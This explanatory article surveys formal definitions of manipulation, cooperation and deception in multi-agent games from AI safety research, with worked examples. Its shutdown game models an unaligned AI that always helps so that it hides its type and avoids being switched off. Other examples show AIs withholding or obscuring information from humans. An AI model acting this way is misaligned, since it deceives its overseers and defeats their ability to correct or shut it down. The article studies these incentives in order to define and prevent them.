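# Manipulation as Lowering Another Agent's Utility, Cooperation as Raising It, and Games with Several Manipulators

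## What does a reader need to know about games, utility and influence?

In game theory and AI safety research, manipulation and cooperation are two ways one agent can influence another. An agent here is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. In some formal accounts, influencing another agent's action is manipulation if it leaves that agent worse off and cooperation if it leaves that agent better off.

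*On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) describes a pandemic in which two people each have an AI assistant that can make two types of vaccine. The two people value the types differently. Each states a preference, and then each assistant makes either 90 vaccines of one type or 50 of each. The assistants can learn the preferences only from what people say. Suppose one assistant can commit to a threat to destroy all the vaccines unless the person on the other team keeps quiet about what they want. That person's best reply is to give in. Their own assistant then can't learn what they want, and the vaccines it makes may suit the team that issued the threat.

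Suppose instead that the same assistant passes on a genuine trial result, and the person on the other team changes their stated preference because of it. The assistant has again changed what someone else's user says, and it may again gain. Most people would call the threat manipulation and the trial result cooperation. To explain why, and to judge less obvious cases, we need a way to measure how well off someone is and a way to work out what would have happened without the influence.

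### Utility, best responses and equilibrium

Utility is a number that ranks outcomes by how much an agent prefers them. Often only the order matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives an agent three outcomes with utilities 3, 2 and 1, then replaces these with 7,326, 12.6 and minus one million. Both sets of numbers carry the same information because they rank the outcomes in the same order. Many theorists infer utility from behaviour rather than feelings, which lets them apply the theory to bees and firms as well as people.

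In a game, each agent's result depends on the other agents' actions as well as its own. An agent's payoff is its utility from one outcome. A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does given what it observes. In the game below, Rosa picks a row and Carl picks a column, neither knowing the other's choice. Rosa's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Carl cooperates | Carl defects |
|---|---|---|
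| Rosa cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Rosa defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Carl cooperates, Rosa gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If Carl defects, she gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is therefore her best response to either choice. A best response is the policy with the highest expected utility given what the other agent does, and expected utility is the average payoff, with each payoff weighted by its probability. Carl faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, though both would have got 3 if they had cooperated. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, each a best response to the rest. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game, because in every other pair of choices at least one of the two gains by switching.

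This is the prisoner's dilemma. In early 1950, Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Albert Tucker came up with the story about prisoners to explain the idea to an audience of psychologists. Two robbers each choose whether to confess (defect) or stay silent (cooperate). If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the other gets ten years. If both confess, they get five years each, and if both stay silent, they get two years each.

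Talking first would not solve the problem for Rosa and Carl unless something enforced their agreement. If Rosa is sure that Carl will keep his word, she does best by breaking hers. Moving one after the other does not help either. If Carl moves second, defecting gets him 4 instead of 3 when Rosa has cooperated, and 1 instead of 0 when she has defected, so he defects in both cases. Rosa can foresee this, so she has to choose between getting 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

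If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator drops from 4 to 2 for both players, and the other payoffs stay the same, the game becomes a stag hunt. The name comes from a story in which two hunters can bring down a stag together or each catch a hare alone. If Carl cooperates, Rosa now prefers to cooperate, which gives her 3 rather than 2. If he defects, she still prefers to defect, which gives her 1 rather than 0. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and both players prefer mutual cooperation.

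They may still end up in the worse equilibrium, because cooperating is risky: a lone cooperator gets 0, while a defector always gets at least 1. Suppose Rosa thinks Carl will cooperate with probability *p*. Her expected utility is 3*p* if she cooperates and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, if she defects, so she should cooperate only if *p* is above one half. At exactly one half she is indifferent, so there is another equilibrium in which each player flips a coin to choose and expects 1.5. This calculation depends on the size of the utilities and not just their order. Such utilities are called cardinal, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to construct them in 1944.

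A collective-action problem is a situation in which each agent's best choice leads to an outcome that all of them like less than another available one. The prisoner's dilemma is always such a problem. The stag hunt becomes one when each player expects the other to defect. An old example with many players is the battle of Delium, mentioned in two of Plato's dialogues. On one modern reading, a soldier in the line reasons that if the defence is going to hold, his presence will make little difference and may get him killed. If it is going to fail, he reasons, staying is even worse. Every soldier can reason this way, so they all run, even if each would have preferred that they all stand and fight.

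To get players to cooperate in the stag hunt, it is enough to give each one good reason to expect the other to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, someone has to change the payoffs. A fine of more than 1 on every defection is enough, because a defector then gets less than the 3 he would have got by cooperating with a cooperator, and less than the 0 he would have got by cooperating with a defector. Armies that executed deserters relied on the same logic, and Thomas Hobbes used it to argue for a government with the power to punish broken promises.

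Both games are what the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings* calls mixed-motive, meaning that the players' objectives partly overlap and partly conflict. In such games, which include most dealings between people, influence that benefits one agent can either help the other, as in cooperation, or harm it, as in manipulation. Influence that benefits one agent always harms the other when their objectives are exactly opposed, and always helps the other when they share all their objectives.

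### Influence diagrams

Researchers use multi-agent influence diagrams to show how one agent's action comes to affect another's and who knows what. A payoff table does not show the first and is a clumsy way to record the second. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) sets out these diagrams as a compact way to draw a game. They have chance nodes for events that no agent controls, decision nodes for the agents' choices, and utility nodes for their payoffs. An arrow into a chance node or a utility node is a causal link, which means that the event or payoff depends on whatever the arrow comes from. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which means that the agent knows the fact the arrow comes from when choosing. Without the arrow, the agent does not know it.

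The smallest useful diagram has three nodes. Take one person and one assistant from the vaccine case.

- The chance node is the person's preference, a weight *θ* between 0 and 1 on type one, which leaves 1 − *θ* for type two.
- The decision node is the assistant's choice of what to make.
- The utility node is *θ* times the number of type-one vaccines plus (1 − *θ*) times the number of type-two vaccines.

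Causal links run from the preference and the decision to the utility. If an information link also runs from the preference to the decision, the assistant knows *θ*. Its best policy is then to make 90 of type one when *θ* is above 5/9, 90 of type two when *θ* is below 4/9, and 50 of each in between. If all values of *θ* are equally likely, this policy has an expected utility of about 67.8. Without the information link, the assistant has to do the same thing whatever the person wants. It then makes 50 of each, which has an expected utility of 50, compared with 45 for making 90 of one type. Knowing the preference therefore raises expected utility by almost 18, and an outsider who can keep the assistant from learning it can remove that gain.

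The same principle applies with several agents. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) defines a policy as a probability for each possible action, given what the agent observes. Once every agent has a policy, the diagram determines how likely each outcome is, and therefore each agent's expected utility. If agent *i* follows policy *πᵢ* and the others follow *π*₋*ᵢ*, its expected utility is EU*ᵢ*(*πᵢ*, *π*₋*ᵢ*). The policy *πᵢ* is a best response to *π*₋*ᵢ* if EU*ᵢ*(*πᵢ*, *π*₋*ᵢ*) ≥ EU*ᵢ*(*π′ᵢ*, *π*₋*ᵢ*) for every other policy *π′ᵢ* available to agent *i*.

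In an example from Koller and Milch, Alice wants to build a patio with an ocean view, but a tree in her neighbour Bob's yard is in the way. She considers poisoning it. Bob cannot tell whether she has done so, but he can see whether the tree is getting sick, and he can pay for a tree doctor. In the diagram, a causal link runs from Alice's decision to the tree's health, and an information link runs from the tree's health to Bob's decision. Alice can therefore influence what Bob does, even though no arrow connects their decisions directly.

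One agent can also influence another through what it lets the other see. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) gives a hiring example in which a firm observes a worker's education but not whether the worker is hard-working or lazy. A job offer raises the worker's utility by 5, while going to university lowers it by 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. If the firm makes offers only to graduates, both kinds of worker gain by getting a degree, so the firm can no longer use the degree to tell them apart.

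The arrows in the original diagrams only have to show statistical dependence. Hammond and colleagues require them to be causal, so we can ask what Bob would have done if Alice had left the tree alone. We have to answer a question like that before we can claim that influence has made somebody worse off.

### Reward learning and assistance games

Reward learning is training in which an AI infers what to aim for from human behaviour or feedback, instead of pursuing a goal that a programmer wrote down. A written goal can easily reward the wrong behaviour. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) repeat the textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward for cleaning up dirt, and whose best policy is to dump the same dirt and clean it up again. They propose what researchers now call the assistance game, in which a person and an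 AI both receive the person's payoff. Only the person knows the goal, so the AI infers it from what the person does. Because they share a payoff, the person has a reason to teach and the AI has a reason to learn, without the designer adding either as a separate objective.

Their example uses paperclips and staples, with the same numbers as the vaccine case. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04 to her, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that assumes she chose as she would alone can conclude only that she prefers paperclips, by an unknown margin. If it started with no idea of her preferences, it will make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she instead makes one of each, and the robot takes this as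 a sign that she is close to indifferent, it will make 50 of each, worth 50 to her, so she gives up 0.04 on her own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's.

So whatever a person does in an assistance game is also a message, and the AI's later actions depend on it. The threat in the vaccine case is worthwhile because the assistant that changes what the person says also changes what that person's own assistant later makes.

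Learning to assist is difficult even when nobody interferes. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied assistance games that run for many rounds, with preferences that can change between rounds. They gave the first efficient learning methods with a proven guarantee. In the long run, the person and assistant together earn at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. The guarantee applies when the sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins. They also proved that there are fundamental limits to what an assistant can learn when an adversary picks the preferences in response to earlier rounds.

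A more basic objection is that the person may have no utility function for the AI to infer. *The Specification Trap* (2025) bases this objection on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some human values have no common measure. An assistance game allows for uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but assumes that one exists. The objection also applies to any definition of manipulation in terms of the target's utility, but it seems to us less serious in simple cases, because someone facing a threat to destroy every vaccine only has to rank a few outcomes.

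### Comparing one agent's utility with another's

The reasoning about Rosa and Carl did not involve comparing her utility with his. As *On interpersonal utility theory* (1971) points out, nothing in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of preference depends on such comparisons. Each agent's utility has its own arbitrary scale, so multiplying all of Carl's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma by ten would not change his reasons to defect.

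Multiplying Carl's payoffs by ten changes only their unit, but it does change which outcome has the highest total. In the original table, mutual cooperation has the highest total, 6, compared with 4 when only one player defects. After the multiplication, mutual cooperation totals 33, but the outcome in which Carl defects while Rosa cooperates totals 40. Anyone who judges by the total would now want Carl to exploit Rosa.

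Narens and Luce (1983) report that many economic theorists have argued that comparisons of utility between people are impossible. *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Binmore, 2009) opens with Jeremy Bentham's remark that one might as well add "20 apples to 20 pears". Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, was more hopeful about bargaining, where differences in utility become comparable because people have to decide how badly they want a thing as well as whether they want it.

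To judge whether a target is worse off, we compare the target's utility with what it would have been otherwise, which doesn't require a common unit for different agents' utilities. We do need one to add their payoffs, for example to say that an assistant's influence harmed one person less than it helped another.

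## How is manipulation defined as lowering another agent's utility?

Francis Rhys Ward gives the clearest version of the definition in an April 2022 post summarising the paper on the vaccine game. An agent has a manipulation incentive if it has an incentive to influence a target's action and this influence lowers the target's utility. It has a cooperation incentive if the influence instead raises the other agent's utility. The term "manipulation" is older than the condition about utility. In 2007, researchers who drew games as influence diagrams were already using it for a route of influence that could either help or harm the target.

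### Pfeffer and Gal's manipulation pattern

Pfeffer and Gal (2007), in *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games*, asked when an agent in an influence diagram has any reason to prefer one of its actions to another. They showed that four patterns of reasoning cover every such case, as long as no agent lets its action depend on information that makes no difference to its own utility. Antos and Pfeffer (2008), in *Using Reasoning Patterns to Simplify Games*, summarise the four patterns:

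- Direct effect: an agent can affect its own utility without going through anyone else's decision.
- Manipulation: agent A cannot affect its own utility directly, but agent B's action can, and A can directly affect B's utility.
- Signalling: A knows something that matters to B, and B's action affects A's utility.
- Revealing-denying: A controls whether B finds out something that matters to B, and B's action affects A's utility.

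Each pattern corresponds to a set of paths in the diagram, so a computer can search for it. In the test for manipulation that Antos and Pfeffer (2012), in *Identifying reasoning patterns in games*, set out, three paths have to exist:

1. a path from A's decision to B's decision, with no other decision in between
2. a path from B's decision to A's utility
3. a path from A's decision to B's utility that does not go through B's decision.

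The first path lets B's choice depend on what A did. The second gives A a reason to want B's response, and the third gives B a reason to respond.

Suppose an employer promises a bonus for finishing a job early. The worker hears the promise, finishing early raises the employer's profit, and the bonus raises the worker's income, so all three paths exist. They also exist when a gangster threatens to burn down a shop unless the owner pays. The test cannot distinguish the bonus from the threat because an arrow in a diagram shows only that one thing affects another, not whether the effect is good or bad. Antos and Pfeffer did not intend the test to make this distinction. They wanted to find decisions that a program could ignore when solving a game, and they associated the manipulation pattern with reciprocity between agents.

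### Ward's first definition

Ward's July 2021 slides, *Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, apply the pattern to AI assistants and combine it with the concept of a control incentive. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) had defined control incentives in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* for a single agent making a single decision.

An agent has a control incentive over a variable if its decision can change the variable and its utility depends on that change. Carey and colleagues use the example of a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer has a control incentive over attendance, because going online affects attendance and attendance affects the results. Student illness also affects the results, but the lecturer cannot change it and so has no control incentive over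 it. An older definition did not require that the agent be able to change the variable. Under that definition, a chess program would always have an incentive over its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to cause it.

Ward's slides give a manipulator M a manipulation incentive over a target T under two conditions:

1. M has a control incentive over T's decision, so there is a path from M's decision to T's decision and on to M's reward.
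2. M can affect T's reward, so there is a path from M's decision to T's reward.

The slides present this as equivalent to Pfeffer and Gal's pattern. Neither condition requires the target's reward to fall, so the employer with the bonus still has a manipulation incentive.

A path also shows only that an incentive is possible. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, proved that an agent can have a control incentive over a variable exactly when a path runs from the agent's decision through the variable to the agent's utility. Even when the path exists, some choices of payoffs and probabilities produce the incentive and others may not. We therefore need the actual payoffs and probabilities to tell whether a manipulator gains and whether the target loses.

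### The shutdown game

The 2022 definition replaces the control incentive with an influence incentive, which Ward and colleagues define formally in their paper on deception. They explain it with a game between an AI and a human who can switch the AI off.

The AI's type, *V*, is 1 if the AI is aligned with the human's preferences and −1 if it is not, with equal chance. The AI knows its type and the human does not. The AI chooses *D*ₛ, which is 1 if it helps people and −1 if it does not. The human sees this choice and then chooses *D*ₜ, which is 1 for leaving the AI on and −1 for shutting it down. Their utilities are:

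AI: *U*ₛ = *V* × *D*ₛ + 10 × *D*ₜ

H: *U*ₜ = *V* × *D*ₜ

An aligned AI gains 1 unit of utility by helping and an unaligned AI loses 1, but both value staying on ten times as much. The human wants to keep an aligned AI and shut down an unaligned one.

Suppose first that the AI reveals its type by helping only if it is aligned. The human's best response is to shut it down whenever it does not help. Suppose instead that the AI always helps, and that the human still follows the same rule. The results are:

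| AI's policy | AI's type | AI's action | Human's action | AI's utility | Human's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals its type | Aligned | Helps | Leaves it on | 11 | 1 |
| Reveals its type | Unaligned | Does not help | Shuts it down | −9 | 1 |
| Always helps | Aligned | Helps | Leaves it on | 11 | 1 |
| Always helps | Unaligned | Helps | Leaves it on | 9 | −1 |

Since the two types are equally likely, an AI that reveals its type has an expected utility of (11 − 9)/2 = 1, and so does the human. If the AI always helps, its expected utility is (11 + 9)/2 = 10 and the human's is 0.

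Always helping is the AI's best response to the human's rule. An unaligned AI gets 9 by helping and −9 by refusing, and an aligned one gets 11 by helping and −11 by refusing. The human's rule is also a best response to an AI that always helps. Because both types of AI act the same way, the human still thinks the AI is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned, and expects 0 whether they leave it on or shut it down. The two policies therefore form a Nash equilibrium.

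The human is indifferent at this equilibrium, and the AI's payoff depends on how the human breaks the tie. If the human shut down a helpful AI half the time, always helping would still be the AI's best response, but the AI's expected payoff would be 0 instead of 10. The human's expected payoff would be 0 in either case.

### The influence incentive

In words, an agent has an influence incentive over a variable if some worse policy of its own would have changed that variable, however the others best responded. Formally, take a Nash equilibrium *π* = (*πᵢ*, *π*₋*ᵢ*), where *πᵢ* is agent *i*'s policy and *π*₋*ᵢ* contains everyone else's. Agent *i* has an incentive to influence a variable *X* at *π* if:

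there exists a policy *π′ᵢ* that is not a best response to *π*₋*ᵢ*, such that for all best responses *π′*₋*ᵢ* to *π′ᵢ*, *X*(*π*) ≠ *X*(*π′ᵢ*, *π′*₋*ᵢ*).

The definition applies to one equilibrium at a time. Games in which agents have private information often have many equilibria, and an agent may have an influence incentive at one but not at another.

"There exists" means that one alternative policy is enough. The alternative must not be a best response, so the agent would lower its own utility by switching to it while the others kept their policies. In the shutdown game, revealing its type is such an alternative for the AI, because doing so gives it a utility of 1 instead of 10 against the human's rule.

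"For all best responses" means that the variable must differ from its equilibrium value whichever best responses the other agents choose to the alternative policy. At the equilibrium, the human always leaves the AI on. If the AI instead reveals its type, the human's only best response is to shut it down when it is unaligned and keep it on when it is aligned. The human's action then differs from the equilibrium, so this alternative establishes an influence incentive. A policy of never helping is also worse for the AI, but it gives the human no information about the AI's type, and one of the human's best responses is still to leave the AI on every time. That policy therefore cannot establish an influence incentive.

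The sign "≠" means that the variable differs with a probability above zero. For example, the human never shuts the AI down at the equilibrium, but does so half the time if the AI reveals its type. If the variable is itself random, such as a coin toss, the comparison has to use the same random draw in both cases. Otherwise the result could differ just because the coin was tossed twice. Ward and colleagues note that a more detailed model, the structural causal game, handles this by putting all chance into separate variables.

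An agent can have an influence incentive over a variable that is of no use to it. In another of the paper's examples, an AI watches a vault that has a 50% chance of containing a diamond. The AI earns 1 for giving the diamond's location in coordinates too precise for the human to understand, and 0 for saying plainly whether the diamond is in the vault. The human earns 1 for guessing correctly whether it is there. The AI gives the coordinates, so the human has to guess and expects to earn 0.5. A plain answer would have changed the guess and earned the human 1, so the AI has an influence incentive over the guess.

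The agent has no control incentive, because the human's guesses don't affect its utility. Everitt and colleagues explicitly exclude such side effects from their version of the control incentive. The change from control to influence therefore widened the definition of manipulation to include harm that does not benefit the manipulator.

### Adding the target's utility

The April 2022 post states the clause about the target's utility only in words, and the conference abstract by Ward and colleagues discusses manipulation without stating it at all. A formula has to be reconstructed from the wording and the definition of influence. The simplest reconstruction uses the same alternative policy for both comparisons. A manipulator *M* has a manipulation incentive over a target *T* at an equilibrium *π* if there is a policy *π′* for *M* that is not a best response, such that for all best responses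 by the others:

*D*ₜ(*π*) ≠ *D*ₜ(*π′*) and EUₜ(*π*) < EUₜ(*π′*).

Here *D*ₜ is the target's action, EUₜ is the target's expected utility, and *π′* in brackets stands for the alternative together with the others' responses to it. For a cooperation incentive, "<" becomes ">". If the target's expected utility is the same either way, this comparison shows neither a manipulation incentive nor a cooperation incentive.

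In the shutdown game, the human's expected utility is 0 at the equilibrium and would have been 1 if the AI had revealed its type. The AI therefore has a manipulation incentive over the human's decision. All of the loss occurs when the AI is unaligned, because an aligned AI behaves the same way under both policies and the human gets 1 either way. The definition nevertheless applies to the policy as a whole, before chance determines the AI's type. The AI has no cooperation incentive because no other policy could have lowered the human's expected utility below 0, which a human who best responds can always get by ignoring what the AI does.

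A cooperation incentive appears in the last example from the deception paper, in which an AI helps to run a nuclear command system. An intelligence report predicts an incoming attack with probability *p*. The AI has not seen the report but decides whether the human gets to read it. The human gets 1 for launching when the report predicts an attack or holding back when it does not, and −1 otherwise. The AI gets 1 if the human does not launch and −1 if the human does. The human acts on the report if it arrives, and otherwise on whatever is more likely. For two values of *p*, the expected utilities are:

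| Chance that the report predicts an attack | AI's choice | AI's expected utility | Human's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Passes on the report | −0.4 | 1 |
| 0.7 | Withholds it | −1 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | Passes on the report | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.3 | Withholds it | 1 | 0.4 |

The AI wants to prevent a launch in both of the following cases, which differ only in the probability of an attack. When an attack is likely, a human without the report would always launch, so the AI shares the report. The human gets a utility of 1 instead of 0.4, so the AI has a cooperation incentive. When an attack is unlikely, a human without the report would never launch, so the AI withholds the report. The human then gets 0.4 instead of 1, so the AI has a manipulation incentive.

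The reconstruction requires only one suitable alternative policy, so an agent can have incentives both to manipulate and to cooperate through the same action. The action may lower the target's utility compared with one policy the agent passed up and raise it compared with another. Whether it counts as manipulation or cooperation can therefore depend on which alternative is used as the baseline.

### Why truth is best for the target

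Ward and colleagues define deception by what the target would do if it knew the truth. Their definitions do not mention the target's utility, but one of their theorems links deception to lower utility. An agent has an incentive to signal a fact if it has an influence incentive over the target's action that would disappear if the target could observe the fact directly. The agent has an incentive to deceive the target about the fact if, in addition, the target acts differently from how it would if it could observe the fact.

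Both conditions hold in the shutdown game. A human who could see the AI's type would shut down every unaligned AI and keep every aligned one, whatever the AI did, so the AI would have no influence. At the equilibrium, however, the human never shuts the AI down.

A policy is truthful if the target acts as though it had observed the fact, whichever best responses the others choose. By the theorem, a truthful policy in a two-player game gives the target the highest expected utility it can get, provided the signaller affects the target's utility only through the target's action.

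The proof begins with the point that a target can always ignore extra information, so observing the fact never lowers its expected utility. Under a truthful policy, the target acts as though it had observed the fact, so it does as well as an informed target. No other policy can give it more, because the signaller has no other way to affect its utility.

The paper writes the condition in terms of probabilities, requiring that the signaller's action give no further information about the target's utility once we know the target's action. Taken literally, this fails in the shutdown game. If the AI reveals its type, its action shows whether it is aligned, which helps to predict the human's utility whatever the human does. The theorem instead needs the causal condition that the paper checks in its example, which is that every path in the diagram from the signaller's action to the target's utility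 runs through the target's action. It also needs the fact in question to be the only relevant thing the signaller could reveal. For example, a car dealer who is honest about a car's mileage but silent about its brakes leaves the buyer worse off than one who is honest about both.

The theorem shows only that deception cannot make the target better off than the truth would. But when there is an incentive to deceive, the target must do worse than an informed target would. If it did as well, its current policy would also be a best response for an informed target, which the definition of deception rules out. So under these conditions, an incentive to deceive is also a manipulation incentive whenever the signaller could have been truthful but would have lost utility by it.

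Deception need not lower the target's utility if the signaller can also affect that utility in some other way. In a modified shutdown game, the human also gets 2 when the AI helps and −2 when it does not. The human's shutdown decision and the equilibrium are unchanged. An AI that always helps still hides its type, but the human now expects 0 + 2 = 2. If the AI revealed its type, it would help only half the time, and the human would expect 1 + 0 = 1. The deception leaves the human better off because an unaligned AI has to do useful work to pass as an aligned one. Under the utility clause, the AI now has a cooperation incentive.

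### Intention, false belief and secrecy

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compares definitions of manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. The 2022 definition uses incentives and harm. It does not require the manipulator to intend anything, the target to believe anything false, or the influence to be secret.

The AI in the vault example does not intend to mislead, since it would give the same coordinates whatever the human guessed. It still has a manipulation incentive, because the human expects 0.5 instead of 1. Threats show that the other two features are also unnecessary. The threatened person in the vaccine game may understand the situation perfectly, and a threat works only if the target knows about it.

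Ward and colleagues point out that people disagree about whether artificial agents have beliefs and intentions. A definition based on policies and payoffs rather than mental states avoids that dispute. It is also broad, which helps anyone who wants a guarantee, because a system that meets a broad standard of truthfulness is not deceptive in any narrower sense.

Ward later worked on a narrower definition of deception. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Toni and colleagues, 2023) bases it on the philosophical literature, and *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates it as three conditions: the deceiver intentionally causes the target's decision, the target has a false belief, and the deceiver does not share that belief. The definition still refers only to behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed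 that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the proposition was false. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have been content with a different policy had the outcome been guaranteed anyway.

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and chooses whether to defend or retreat. The target sees this choice and wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 if it is not attacked, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. At the equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller that defends intends to prevent an attack, because it would retreat if the target were not going to attack either way. The target acts as though the signaller were strong, and the weak signaller knows this is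 false, so all three conditions hold.

Applying the utility clause leads to the same conclusion here. Always defending gives the signaller an expected utility of 2.9, compared with 2.8 if it retreated when weak, and lowers the target's from 1 to 0.9. The two definitions differ in the vault example, where the human loses utility although the AI does not intend to affect the guess.

Other researchers treat the missing features as central to manipulation. Carroll and colleagues note that covertness is one way to tell manipulation from persuasion, since people who do not know they are being influenced cannot consent and may fail to resist. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation by its process, as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens the target's capacity to reason. It treats coercion, which forcibly restricts the target's options, as separate,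 so the threat in the vaccine game would probably count as coercion.

### Having an incentive and acting on it

In the April 2022 post, an agent has an incentive to do something if doing it is a consequence of acting optimally. In everyday speech, by contrast, people can have an incentive to do something and not do it. An influence incentive exists at an equilibrium, where every agent is already playing a best response. In the shutdown game, for example, the AI that has the manipulation incentive is already hiding its type.

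A real system may not behave like the agent in the model. Carroll and colleagues list reasons why a system might not pursue an incentive, including limited data, too little training, low capacity and training that settles on a merely adequate policy. They also argue that a system can manipulate people without an incentive to do so. For example, a system with random initial settings could manipulate people by chance, though this is extremely unlikely. A manipulation incentive in a model is therefore a reason to expect a capable system trained on those payoffs to manipulate people, but it does not prove that any particular system does.

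The distinction also matters for prevention, because designers can either remove an incentive or leave it in place and block the behaviour. Everitt and colleagues give an example of removal in which an AI recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The AI may gain by changing users' opinions, for instance if more emotional users are easier to predict. The designers could instead train a separate model of the user's original preferences and reward the AI for the clicks that model predicts. Changing the user's opinions would no longer raise the AI's reward, but the AI would still have a reason to recommend posts the user likes.

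Sahbane and colleagues tried both approaches. One method removed the signaller's influence over the target during training. The other, which they call shielding, left that influence in place but accepted only candidate policies that passed a check for deception. In the war game, an agent trained without either method learned to deceive, while both methods produced the best honest policy.

In their second game, the target has to bet on a number that only the signaller knows. The signaller usually gains when the bet is right, but one time in ten it gains more from a particular wrong bet. Shielding again produced the best honest policy, which was to report the number every time. The agent whose influence they had removed learned nothing, because it could earn only by influencing the target, and the target lost its only source of information. Removing all influence therefore prevented cooperation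 as well as manipulation. Both games are small enough to solve by hand. Shielding may be impractical in larger games because it has to start from a policy already known to be safe and check every possible case.

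## Does lower utility pick out manipulation?

To say that an agent's influence lowers a target's utility, we have to say what it is lower than. Suppose a saver keeps money in a bank account and can buy only the funds that an adviser mentions. The adviser has three policies:

| Adviser's policy | Saver's action | Adviser's utility | Saver's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | Keeps the account | 0 | 5 |
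| Recommends a high-commission fund | Buys it | 3 | 7 |
| Recommends the best fund | Buys it | 1 | 10 |

The adviser recommends the high-commission fund, which raises the saver's utility by 2 compared with silence but lowers it by 3 compared with the best advice. The recommendation is therefore cooperation if the baseline is silence and manipulation if the baseline is the best advice.

The formula reconstructed earlier classifies the adviser's policy as both manipulation and cooperation, because each label requires only one suitable alternative policy. Both of the adviser's other policies would have been worse for the adviser and would have changed what the saver did. The policy counts as manipulation because recommending the best fund would have left the saver better off, and as cooperation because silence would have left the saver worse off.

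Suppose a mugger threatens to shoot a man unless he hands over his wallet, and the man complies. The mugger could instead have shot him first and taken the wallet, at the risk of a much longer prison sentence. The man would then have handed over nothing and been far worse off, so the mugger has a cooperation incentive over the man's decision. If we required every alternative policy to leave the target better off, the mugger would have no manipulation incentive at all, so we have to pick one baseline policy instead.

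The payoffs do not determine which comparison to use. If a stranger on a train mentions the high-commission fund, the saver is lucky to hear of it, and silence seems the right comparison. If the saver pays an adviser to find the best fund and the adviser recommends the high-commission one, the adviser has let them down. The payoffs can be the same in both cases, but the cases differ in what the speaker owes the saver, which is a moral or legal question that someone has to answer before doing the calculation.

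For AI systems, even "no influence" is hard to define. One simple baseline for a recommender system, which chooses what users of a website see, is the user's state of mind before using it. But people change anyway, as Carroll and colleagues point out, and many changes are good for them, such as learning the news. Some researchers instead estimate how users would have changed without the system, but "without the system" could mean a random feed, a feed with the newest posts first, a competitor's feed or no website at all. This baseline also treats any change that would have happened anyway as harmless, even if users would have become more polarised.

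### Harm has the same baseline problem

Definitions of harm have to deal with this too. On the most widely accepted one, an action harms someone if they would have been better off overall had the agent not done it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a formula. They compare what happened with what would have happened under a default action, which could be no treatment, a placebo or standard medical practice:

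harm = the expected value of max(0, utility under the default − actual utility)

benefit = the expected value of max(0, actual utility − utility under the default)

The gain in expected utility over the default equals the benefit minus the harm. In their example, half of all patients with a disease die without treatment. A mild drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. A risky drug cures 80% and kills the other 20%. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the results are:

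| Treatment | Survival rate | Benefit | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild drug | 80% | 0.3 | 0 |
| Risky drug | 80% | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Both drugs raise expected utility by 0.3, but with the risky drug, one patient in ten dies who would have lived without treatment. Ward's definition uses only the change in expected utility, so advice with the same pattern of results as the risky drug would count as cooperation. Anyone who cares about these deaths would need to measure harm separately.

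Survival rates alone don't determine this harm. The risky drug's patients die 20% of the time, but we don't know how many of those who died would have lived without it, so the harm could be anything from 0 to 0.2. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) uses the same measure of harm, also relative to a baseline decision, and proves that an AI's behaviour can narrow down how much harm it believes its decisions cause, but only to a range.

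A comparison with what would otherwise have happened also fails when someone else was about to do the same damage. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake. Rebels were about to kill everyone in the camp, so the refugees would have died anyway, but most people would still say that the drone harmed them. The definition of causation the paper uses lets us hold some facts fixed as they actually were. If we hold fixed the fact that the rebels never attacked, the refugees would have lived without the bomb.

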